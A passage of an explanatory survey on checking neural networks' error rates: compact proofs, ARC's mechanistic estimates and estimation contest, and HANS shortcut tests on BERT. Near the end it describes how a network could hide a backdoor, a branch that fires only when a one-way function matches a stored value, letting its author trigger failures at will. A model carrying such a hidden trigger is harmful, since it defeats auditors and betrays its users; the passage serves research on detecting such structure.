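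The explanation shows where such assumptions do little harm. Since attention rises steeply with the size of the number, all numbers well below the largest receive little weight. The program can therefore treat them as one group and assume that each affects the scores as badly as the worst one does. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, as in 39, 39, 39, 40, the program counts the sequence as an error.

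Separate worst cases can contradict each other, as interval bounds did in the network with two ReLUs. Suppose that two parts of a network contribute

f = −10y

g = 10y + 0.1z

to the margin by which the right answer wins, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The total is 0.1z, so its true minimum is 0. Minimising the parts separately gives f = −10, with y = 1, and g = 0, with y = 0 and z = 0. The resulting bound of −10 is valid but useless, because it gives y two different values at once.

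The mean+diff trick removes the contradiction by averaging g over the two values of z and adding that average, 10y + 0.05, to f. The sum is −10y + 10y + 0.05 = 0.05 for every y. The remainder of g, 0.1z − 0.05, is at least −0.05, so the bound is now 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, the true minimum.

If f also depends on a third variable, x, the program still needs to examine only two variables at a time, x with y and then y with z. The trick works well when g changes much more with y than with z. Otherwise, the bound is still valid but may be worse than before. In the proofs about the 151 networks, the trick raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. To decide where to apply it, Gross and colleagues had to know which parts of the network hardly vary with which numbers.

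### Whether better explanations give better bounds

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming that the structure used in the proof is correct. They call this count the unexplained dimensionality. A brute-force proof treats the network as an arbitrary table with 64 scores for each of 64^4 sequences, or 64^5 = 2^30 entries. The cubic proof replaces this with three tables of 64 × 64 entries and two of 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800, which rounds to the 2^14 that they report. The sub-cubic proofs have an unexplained dimensionality between 2^12 and 2^13.

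By these figures, the proofs are a great improvement on treating the network as a black box, but a much smaller one relative to its 8,320 weights. The cubic proof leaves more numbers unexplained than there are weights, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between about half as many as there are weights and about the same number.

Gross and colleagues found that, across all their proofs, those with fewer unexplained dimensions were generally shorter but proved lower accuracies, so more understanding seemed to go with worse bounds. They identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a whole collection reverses within its groups. Shorter proofs tend to give lower bounds because they use a simpler picture of the network and discard more detail. Among proofs of the same type and length, a more faithful explanation should give a higher bound.

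They tested this on proofs that replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which the score depends on the number attended to and barely on the last number. Singular value decomposition splits any such table into patterns and gives the strength of each as a singular value. The strongest pattern's singular value averaged about 7,800, and the second strongest's averaged about 13. The ratio of the two varied among the 151 networks, and a higher ratio means the single pattern is more faithful.

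Networks with a higher ratio tended to have higher bounds. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in bounds. In four further sets of networks, with longer lists or a larger vocabulary, it accounted for between 22% and 42%, so other differences between the networks must explain most of the variation. These results support the link between faithfulness and tight bounds, but only as a correlation among very similar networks and for one measure of faithfulness.

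### How small errors add up to a useless bound

The part of the network that an explanation leaves out may be small and still ruin the proof. The table of attention scores is the product of four weight matrices. In the network they studied most closely, Gross and colleagues subtracted the main pattern and several weaker ones from this table, leaving a remainder with no visible structure. Within any row, the remainder's entries differ by less than 1.85. On the same scale, moving from one number to the next larger one adds about 7 to the attention score, so the remainder is much too small to stop the network from attending more to larger numbers.

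Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which is part of the computation that the shorter proofs are meant to avoid. A bound that takes less computation uses the largest singular value of each matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For the four matrices that make up the remainder, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, which gives a bound of about 43 on the difference between two entries, 23 times the true figure. With an error of 43, the proof cannot rule out that 34 receives more attention than 40, because six steps contribute only 42.

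The bound is so loose because it multiplies four worst cases. It would be accurate only if each matrix's output pointed in exactly the direction that the next matrix stretches most. The directions don't line up this way in the trained network, but Gross and colleagues knew of no short proof of this. Even applying the method to the multiplied-out remainder gives 10.7, which is almost six times too large.

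They regard a bound of 43 as large but still usable. When they approximated the separate matrices more crudely, the error bound rose to orders of magnitude above the true error, and the proof established nothing useful about accuracy. For example, when they bounded the direct path's remainder by singular values alone, the proved accuracy fell to 0.0003%, about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Tracking the largest difference within each row of a matrix instead raised it to 63.3%.

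Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless noise" and expect it to affect other networks. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-intelligible explanation of why errors don't build up from one component to the next. The networks here have only one layer, but if a proof overestimated the error by a factor of two at each of 40 stages, the final bound would be about a trillion times too large. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, which would give up the guarantee.

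### Modular addition

The networks that find a maximum lack the multilayer perceptrons in which most transformers do much of their computation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to a multilayer perceptron. The transformers in the paper add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11.

Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles. For a few frequencies k, the network gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. They had also described the numbers that enter and leave the multilayer perceptron. But they had confirmed what it did in between by running it on every pair of inputs, which does not explain how it works.

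Yip and colleagues found that the multilayer perceptron approximates an integral, the area under a curve. The relevant identity is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

Each unit computes the height of the curve at one angle φ, and its weights determine the width of a rectangle with that height. The network adds up the rectangles to estimate the area under the curve. The weights fit this explanation closely. The formula contains φ in its first factor and 2φ in its second, and the angle in each unit's output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights. The angles are also spread fairly evenly around the circle.

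Calculating an upper bound on the error requires only the widths and positions of the rectangles and the maximum slope of the curve. Since these don't depend on a, b or c, one calculation covers all inputs. For the four frequencies in the main network, Yip and colleagues proved bounds ranging from 48% to 70% of the average size of the integral. The actual error is 3% to 5%.

The bound is thus more than ten times too high in every case. Where the rectangles overlap next to a gap, the two errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues could not find a computationally efficient way to include this in the proof. Their result also covers only the output of the multilayer perceptron, in particular the part of the ReLU that behaves like an absolute value, and doesn't give a lower bound on how often the whole network adds correctly.

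They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every relevant unit used the same main frequency for its input and output. These networks had 358 frequencies between them, and the actual error was below 10% for 82% of those frequencies. The median bound in those cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that did not use the explanation. The integral therefore describes many of the networks, but not all.

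The integral explained only part of the mechanism, even in the main network. If each unit used only its strongest frequency, each frequency's contribution should shrink when cos(k(a − b)/2) is close to zero, which would make some pairs of numbers harder to add. The network's scores showed little sign of this. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker signal in each unit at twice its main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer in just those cases.

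### Group operations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare conflicting explanations. Their main task involves the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must output xy, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as combining them. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group.

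Two teams had already explained how small networks do this. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that its units sort rearrangements into classes, such as those that move the first object to the third place, and rule out classes that cannot contain the answer. Wu and colleagues found that both had described real features of the weights without showing how the units work together.

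In their own explanation, a rearrangement swaps the vectors in a small set among themselves, and the network has units for every pair of vectors in the set. An idealised network built exactly to this plan would give a candidate answer z a score that depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. For the correct answer, z = xy, this is x⁻¹xyy⁻¹, which leaves everything in place. The correct answer therefore gets the same score for every pair of inputs. The best wrong answer's score is also the same for every pair, so running the idealised network on one pair is enough to check all 14,400.

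A trained network only approximates this plan, so the proof also needs a bound on how much it differs from an idealised network that follows the plan exactly. Suppose that, for some pair of inputs, the correct answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network. If the difference between the networks can reduce this lead by at most 6 points, the trained network must also answer correctly. The proved accuracy is the proportion of pairs for which the lead is larger than the greatest possible reduction.

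Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. For 45% of them, the proof established an accuracy of at least 95%, and for about half it established nothing. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, while running the networks on all the pairs took 2.20 seconds and showed that they were 100% accurate. At this size the time saved has no practical value, and the proofs mainly serve to test the explanation.

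When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a good bound, they found that many departed from the explanation. In some, certain pairs of vectors had no units. In others, a quantity that should have been constant varied between units. Across the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average proved accuracy was 91.7%. These networks were just as accurate as the others, so counting wrong answers could not have shown that the explanation fitted only some networks. However, the networks in which the quantity varied had a worse loss, which also reflects how strongly a network favours the correct answer.

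The explanation in terms of classes gave a bound of 0% for every network. A tight bound would have been strong evidence for the explanation, but a poor one doesn't prove it false. Wu and colleagues accept that it describes part of the mechanism, and that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof. Someone else might get a better bound from the same idea.

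Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation with interventions on the network's activations. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be correct, and the results again favored the explanation. Such results were therefore weak evidence that an explanation was correct, although the interventions might have exposed a wrong one. In this case, the attempt at a proof revealed gaps that the interventions had missed.

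*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess explanations from any other method, and cites a study by Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as part of this work. Gross and colleagues left open whether the approach can work on larger models. They argue that this depends largely on whether researchers can explain such models faithfully and in detail, because the parts of their own proofs that they could not shorten seemed to correspond to parts of the network they did not understand. In the networks that find a maximum, this part was the copying path. They could see that it copied numbers but did not know how its matrices did this, so every proof still had to multiply the matrices out.

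## Small and random networks: error rates estimated from weights

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing the worst-case bounds that weakened their proofs with estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has centred its research on such estimates. It is looking for an algorithm that estimates from a network's weights how often the network fails. The estimate should be more accurate than one a tester could get with the same amount of computation, though it would not be a guaranteed bound.

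In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrated the idea with a failure that occurs only when three conditions hold at once. If each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that the three are independent, the failure rate is 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18. Random testing would need about 10^18 inputs to find one failure. A tester who knows the structure can measure each condition separately with about a million samples, or about 3 million in total.

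Three million samples give only a rough figure, because a million tests of a one-in-a-million condition produce no hits 37% of the time. A more serious problem is that the saving depends entirely on independence, which the samples can't confirm, so the evidence for it has to come from the network's structure. If the three conditions coincided for one input in a billion, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion, and 3 million samples would still have a 99.7% chance of containing no failure.

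ARC has in mind an explanation of this structure written in a formal language. An algorithm would take the explanation as input and calculate the estimate. The explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, and ARC does not expect people to find the structure by reading weights.

### Matching the accuracy of sampling

ARC still has no formal definition of a mechanistic estimate. As a rule of thumb, it suggests checking that the method uses no random sampling, though it says this rule is not entirely correct.

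Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0. An algorithm then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets a 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1, because sampling treats the 100 inputs as representative. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known outputs but keeps the estimate of 0 for the other million or so inputs unless there is a structural reason to expect the same behavior from them. If the network always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until someone explains why it does.

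The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, given the right explanation, deduction need never do worse than sampling. For every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter, that together meet three conditions for any tolerance ε:

- **Time:** the estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
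- **Error:** its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples achieve on average.
- **Method:** the estimator is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator may use as much time as 10,000 runs of the network. If the network fails on 5% of inputs, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the estimator's typical error may be at most 0.01 × √0.0475, or about 0.2 percentage points.

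In this form, anyone could satisfy the principle by writing the answer into the explanation. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, c and x, and asks for the average over x at a randomly chosen c. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G(c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

where M is the network and G(c) is the estimate. The explanation can't depend on c, and it is usually too short to list an answer for every possible c.

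ARC supports the principle by arguing that if a network's average differs from a naive estimate by more than chance would explain, something in the network's structure must cause the difference. In the circuit (x1 and x2) and (x2 and x3), where each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying the two gives a naive estimate of 1/16. The true figure is 1/8 because both brackets use x2. An explanation that includes the shared bit would correct the estimate.

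When a mechanistic estimator has no more structure to use, it may run the network. If only ten of a circuit's 100 input bits matter, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of those ten. If it has time for only half of them, it should keep its prior estimate for the rest. ARC's general claim, which remains unproven, is only that deduction can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks because they contain so much structure.

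### A network with ten weights

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases for understanding a network completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* focuses on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a few internal units after each. The numbers come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

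The smallest of these networks has two units and ten weights. It reads two numbers, x and then y, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC also constructed a version by hand that is always right. After reading x, its units hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). After reading y, they hold

ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y)

The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, which equals y − x. The score for the second position is x − y. The first position therefore wins if x is smaller, and the second wins if y is smaller.

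The trained network has the same arrangement with less tidy weights. ARC first rescales the units so that the weights on the incoming numbers are exactly 1 and −1, which changes none of the outputs. When x is positive, the units end up holding

ReLU(y − αx) and ReLU(γx − y), where α is between 0 and 1 and γ is at least 1

Let D be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. It should be positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger. For some positive numbers u and v,

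D = v × ReLU(γx − y) − u × ReLU(y − αx)

There are three cases:

- If y is below αx, only the second unit is on and D = v(γx − y). This is positive, which is correct because y is smaller than x.
- If y is above γx, only the first unit is on and D = −u(y − αx). This is negative, which is correct because y is larger than x.
- If y lies between αx and γx, both units are on and D = (uα + vγ)x − (u + v)y.

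The network can make mistakes only in the third case. It changes its answer where (uα + vγ)x equals (u + v)y, but it should change where x equals y. ARC found that the two coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048 (2^11). If the coefficient of x is larger, the network gets the order wrong when x is 1 and y is 1.0002, but right when x is 1 and y is 1.001. Negative values of x lead to the same three cases, with the network's other two weights between units in place of α and γ.

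To turn this mismatch into an error rate, plot every input as a point with coordinates x and y. The correct boundary is the line y = x. The slope of the network's boundary differs from 1 by 1/2,048, which tilts it by half that amount, 1/4,096 of a radian. The mistakes lie in two thin wedges between the lines, one for positive x and one for negative x, and together these span 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs of independent standard normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the wedges' share of the full circle:

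(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/12,900

ARC rounds this to 1 in 13,000 and reports that it is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach similar precision.

### Counting what remains surprising

ARC also used a method called surprise accounting to judge whether this explanation is complete. The method counts in bits how much of a coincidence the network's accuracy would be. A check that could equally well have gone either way adds one bit, and a match to one part in 2^11 adds eleven. The total also includes any surprise about the accuracy that remains once the explanation is known. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights.

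| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between units is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Match between the coefficients in the two middle regions | 22 |
| Accuracy, given all of the above | about 0 |
| **Total** | **about 40** |

The third row seems to count the same facts twice. In the outer regions, the sizes of the weights between units already determine which coefficient is larger, so 36 bits would be enough. The figure on the other side of the comparison, about 40 bits of optimisation from training, is less certain. ARC considers it plausible because training probably had to tune the coefficients until they nearly matched, but gives no measurement.

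This analysis goes through the network's linear regions one at a time. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and so does the surprise. The total surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is the most that training could have supplied.

### From 32 weights to 432

The next network ARC studied has four units and 32 weights, and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The researchers used approximate symmetries among the weights to avoid checking every region separately. They produced two estimates, which required different amounts of computation and were about as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it was for the smaller one.

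A network with 16 units and 432 weights has so far defeated the same team. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC understands five of its units fairly well. Call the first two A and B. When the network reads a new number x, they change approximately as follows:

new A = ReLU(A + B)

new B = ReLU(x − A − B)

Suppose the list begins 0.3, 1.2, 0.7. After the first number, A is 0 and B is 0.3. After the second, A is 0.3 and B is 0.9. After the third, A is 1.2 and B is 0. The sum A + B is the largest number so far, or zero if all have been negative, and B is how much the latest number raised that sum.

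Three more units build on these two. One holds the overall maximum minus the latest number. The other two each hold the maximum with one recent number left out, again minus the latest number. These leave-one-out maxima help with this task because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, and leaving out any other number doesn't change it. In the list 0.3, 1.2, 0.7, for example, only leaving out 1.2 lowers the maximum, to 0.7. ARC designed a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

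The hand-built network needs 22 units, but the trained one has only 16, so it can't be an exact copy of this design. The 11 units that ARC has not explained are mostly more densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in its design. The descriptions of the five understood units are also approximations. Their errors grow as the units become more complex, and ARC did not track them. The analysis makes it plausible that the network performs well, but ARC can't use it to predict which lists the network gets wrong, or even to show that the error rate is 4.7% rather than 1% or 10%.

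A tester could measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points by running 10,000 random lists, which takes roughly 30 million multiplications. ARC has set an open challenge to match this with a mechanistic estimate, and would consider success a major research breakthrough. Because one estimate might be close by luck, a method has to do well on average over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights. When ARC announced a contest on random networks in May 2026, it still described estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

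### Passing a distribution through a network

The contest followed a result on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights and the same width n in every layer. Their algorithm uses the weights to estimate the average of each output when the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. It never runs the network on an input, so no test input could trigger different behavior.

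The algorithm describes each layer's activations with cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Those of third order and above are zero for a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The calculation, known as cumulant propagation, has four steps:

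1. For the inputs, set every average to 0, every variance to 1 and all other cumulants to 0.
2. When the network multiplies by weights, transform the cumulants accordingly. The variance of 3x1 + 4x2, for example, is 9 + 16 = 25.
3. When it applies a ReLU, approximate the ReLU by a polynomial that fits best where the activations usually lie, and calculate the new cumulants from that.
4. Repeat for each layer, keeping cumulants only up to a chosen order K. At the end, return the averages of the outputs.

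In the example from the second step, the sum has a standard deviation of 5, and the average of its ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This formula is exact because a sum of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. The ReLU's output is not Gaussian, since it is zero half the time. Suppose the next unit subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU. An algorithm that kept only the average and variance and treated the distribution as Gaussian would estimate an average of 1.162, while the true value is 1.152.

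The same shortcut is much less accurate for rare events. The first ReLU's output exceeds 15 about once in 740 inputs, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would exceed 15 only about once in 240,000. Higher-order cumulants can correct part of such an error. The shortcut also works better in wide networks, because each unit sums many small contributions, and such sums tend to be close to Gaussian.

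Wu and colleagues found that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows, but only if the algorithm treats repeated units correctly. The covariance between two different units is small in a wide network, so the algorithm can approximate it roughly, but a unit's variance (its covariance with itself) does not shrink with width and needs a more careful calculation. For odd K, the algorithm also tracks one summary number from the next order. When the researchers removed these two refinements, the error stopped falling as networks got wider.

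### Faster than sampling, on average

For a network of width n, reaching a mean squared error of about ε² by sampling takes 1/ε² runs. Each run multiplies by matrices with n² entries, so the running time grows as n²/ε². The best algorithm takes time that grows as n/ε², so it is faster by a factor proportional to n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, requires ε² to be of order 1/n² or smaller, and covers only polynomial activation functions. This excludes ReLU, but Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof to it.

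The researchers tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion random inputs to establish the true averages. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers and cumulants up to fourth order, they did worse than sampling. When compared by running time, the algorithms often do worse than sampling because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

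To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the unit's input exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would require. With that many samples, a tester who sees no event can only say that the probability is probably below about 1 in 2,000. The algorithm's typical error was less than 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000. It beat all the other methods they tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

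These results do not guarantee anything about one trained network. The algorithm estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, but the theorem limits only the squared error averaged over all random draws of the weights. At most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times this average, and the estimate gives no way to tell which ones. Even that limit does not apply to a trained network, because training does not draw weights at random. The error formula for sampling, by contrast, holds for any network because the tester chooses the inputs at random.

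An earlier study did estimate rare events in trained models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton asked how often small transformers produce a particular token when this is too rare to measure by sampling. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them.
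- Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's output scores on ordinary inputs, and uses it to estimate how often more extreme scores occur.

Both methods did better than plain sampling in these trained models, and importance sampling, which looks for inputs that cause the rare output, did best. That approach fails if nobody can find such inputs. ARC gives the example of a model that causes a catastrophe when it is shown the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody has factorised.

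### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for programming contests, opened a competition to improve on these methods. Entrants submit an algorithm that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average activation of each unit in the last layer, within a fixed limit on computation. ARC acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. It allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling.

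The first main phase ended on 31 July. Its networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in this phase were mostly variations on sampling. For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 units and 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive. Entries close on 17 October 2026, so there was no final ranking as of early October.

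Some of the published entries are hard to classify as either sampling or deduction. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), skye_nygaard runs each network on a fixed set of inputs that forms a spherical 5-design, which means that for any polynomial up to degree five, the average over the set equals the average over the whole sphere. The entrant reports that this scored 4.2 times better than a sampling reference in the first phase. A second-phase entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combines two estimates, weighting a form of covariance propagation at 75% and sampling at 25%. As the title suggests, their errors partly offset each other.

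Most of the leading methods remain unknown. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey by a participant, cites one entrant who counted 864 submissions, out of 1,405, that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The networks in the first phase were much deeper than those on which the method had worked well, so the results do not contradict the theorem about wide networks. They do count against ARC's expectation that the best algorithms would be mechanistic, at least for networks of that shape.

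### Trained networks and hidden structure

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because it can safely ignore higher-order cumulants, but ignoring them may not be safe after training. Suppose that two units independently take the value 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third always equals their product. The averages and pairwise covariances are all zero, so an algorithm that stopped at second order would treat the units as unrelated and estimate that all three are −1 in an eighth of cases. This never happens, because the product of −1 and −1 is 1. The relationship appears only in a third-order cumulant. In a large trained network, the important relationships could involve many more units at once, and no algorithm can track every combination.

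ARC accepts this objection. It proposes giving the algorithm advice about which higher-order cumulants to track, and updating this advice after every training step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each training step as an inductive step, and it expects the inductive steps to be much harder.

ARC has reported only partial progress, on networks with one very wide hidden layer of random weights and a trained output layer. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work for these networks. It proposes instead to store extra information about the trained layer in the explanation and use this to calculate a long sum, but by the end of 2025 it had not found an efficient general method for doing so. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary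 training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable once the weights were no longer random.

The matching sampling principle is also incomplete, because it is only a claim that a good explanation exists and includes no method for finding one. ARC therefore has a second version, in which an algorithm observes the whole of training and builds the explanation as the network learns, using about as much computation as the training. ARC considers doubling the computation well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. But this version needs a record of training, so it would not help an auditor who has only the finished weights.

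It also does not require the estimator to check the explanation, so a wrong explanation can produce a wrong estimate. In the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, a wrong explanation could weaken the bound but not make it false. ARC replies that checking each explanation is unnecessary if the explaining algorithm provably gives accurate estimates on average over the randomness of training. That would again be a guarantee about an average, and the estimate for the network in use might still be inaccurate.

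Somebody could also hide a network's behaviour on purpose. For example, a third version of the list program could apply a one-way function to its input. Such a function is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. If the result equals a stored 256-bit value, the program returns the smallest number instead of the largest. A programmer who read this code would see the branch but could not tell which lists trigger it, or whether any list does.

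There are 10^30 possible lists and about 10^77 possible 256-bit values, so a randomly chosen value would almost certainly match no list. If the author got the value by running the function on a list of their own, at least one list triggers the branch. A failure on one list in 10^30 would hardly change an estimate of the average failure rate, but the author can use that list to make the program fail whenever they like. A network could in principle contain the same construction, spread over many weights so that even the branch was hard to see.

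ARC proposes explaining the process that chose the weights as well as the weights themselves. A record of how the author made the list program would include the list used to calculate the stored value. ARC conjectures that whenever a training process has enough computation to find some hidden structure, an explaining algorithm with similar resources can keep track of it. Wu and colleagues likewise expect estimates for deliberately chosen weights to require access to the process that selected those weights. A developer who trained the network could keep such a record, but someone who received the weights from an untrusted source would have to do without it.

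The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for standard normal numbers but not for the prompts people send to a language model. ARC suggests using a second network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs, and analysing the two networks as one. The estimate would then apply to the inputs the second network generates, and any difference between these and real prompts would remain untested.

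## Sentence-pair classifiers: contrast tests for a shortcut

A contrast test needs only a network's outputs, whereas proofs and mechanistic estimates start from its weights. Researchers can therefore use contrast tests on networks that are far too large to analyse, but they must first suspect a particular fault. A well-known example concerns classifiers for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

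MNLI, the standard collection for this task, has 392,702 training pairs. By 2019, BERT, a transformer from Google, labeled 84% of the MNLI test pairs correctly. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that BERT and similar classifiers used a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first.

The training data gave them reason to think so. Among the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the answer is "yes" in 2,158 and something else in only 261. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A network could learn a second shortcut for these, answering "no" when the second sentence drops a "not", and keep the first shortcut.

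### A pair on which grammar and the shortcut disagree

Ordinary pairs rarely show which rule a classifier follows, because both rules usually give the same answer. Swapping two nouns is enough to separate them:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Answer by grammar | Answer by word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | yes | yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | no | yes |

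McCoy and colleagues built a collection of sentence pairs called HANS by writing 30 templates and generating 1,000 pairs from each. The shortcut gives the right answer for only half of the pairs. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the shortcut. In one, any unbroken run of words from the first sentence counts as implied, but "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced". In the other, any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence counts as implied, but "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept". They chose nouns and verbs that go together in any combination, so that a classifier could not use plausibility to get the answer.

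"Right for the Wrong Reasons" trained four classifiers on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN receives a diagram of each sentence's grammar, and BERT is a transformer. Random guessing would get 50% accuracy on HANS.

| Classifier | MNLI test | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong: overlap | Run of words | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
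| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Scores this far below 50% are more informative than scores near 50% would have been. A classifier that had general difficulty with the sentences would make mistakes on both the "yes" and the "no" examples. Crowd workers found HANS difficult, but they were right about equally often when the answer was "yes" (75%) and when it was "no" (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

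BERT did not always follow the shortcut. It was right on about half of the pairs in which the first sentence begins with a word such as "if" or "unless" and the second repeats the clause after that word. It was also right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of the pairs in which the second sentence only swapped the subject and object.

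DA's architecture gives it no access to word order, so we can tell without an experiment that it will fail on such swaps. It must treat "The lawyer visited the doctor" exactly like "The doctor visited the lawyer". If it classifies a sentence as implying itself, it must also classify that sentence as implying the version with the nouns swapped. This is true for every such pair, whatever the weights. BERT does have access to word order, so its failure must come from what it learned.

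Earlier work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects in other tasks, so McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the network's capacity. To test this, they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, and BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on every part of HANS.

The improvement was less general than this suggests. In a further experiment, the researchers withheld some templates from the extra training data, including the one for valid passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which implies "The tourists supported the authors". BERT's accuracy on that template fell from 100% to 0%. The extra data still contained passives with the answer "no", so training on it had probably taught BERT to reject all passives, replacing one shortcut with another. The researchers noticed this only because they had tested BERT on the withheld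 templates.

### A hundred copies with the same test score

The HANS results could have been specific to one training run. To test this, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the BERT classifier on MNLI (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019). All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small final layer that outputs the label.

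On ordinary MNLI pairs, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. On the HANS pairs where full word overlap gives the wrong answer, they scored between 5% and 55%. The range was wider still for single templates:

| HANS template (correct answer "no") | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
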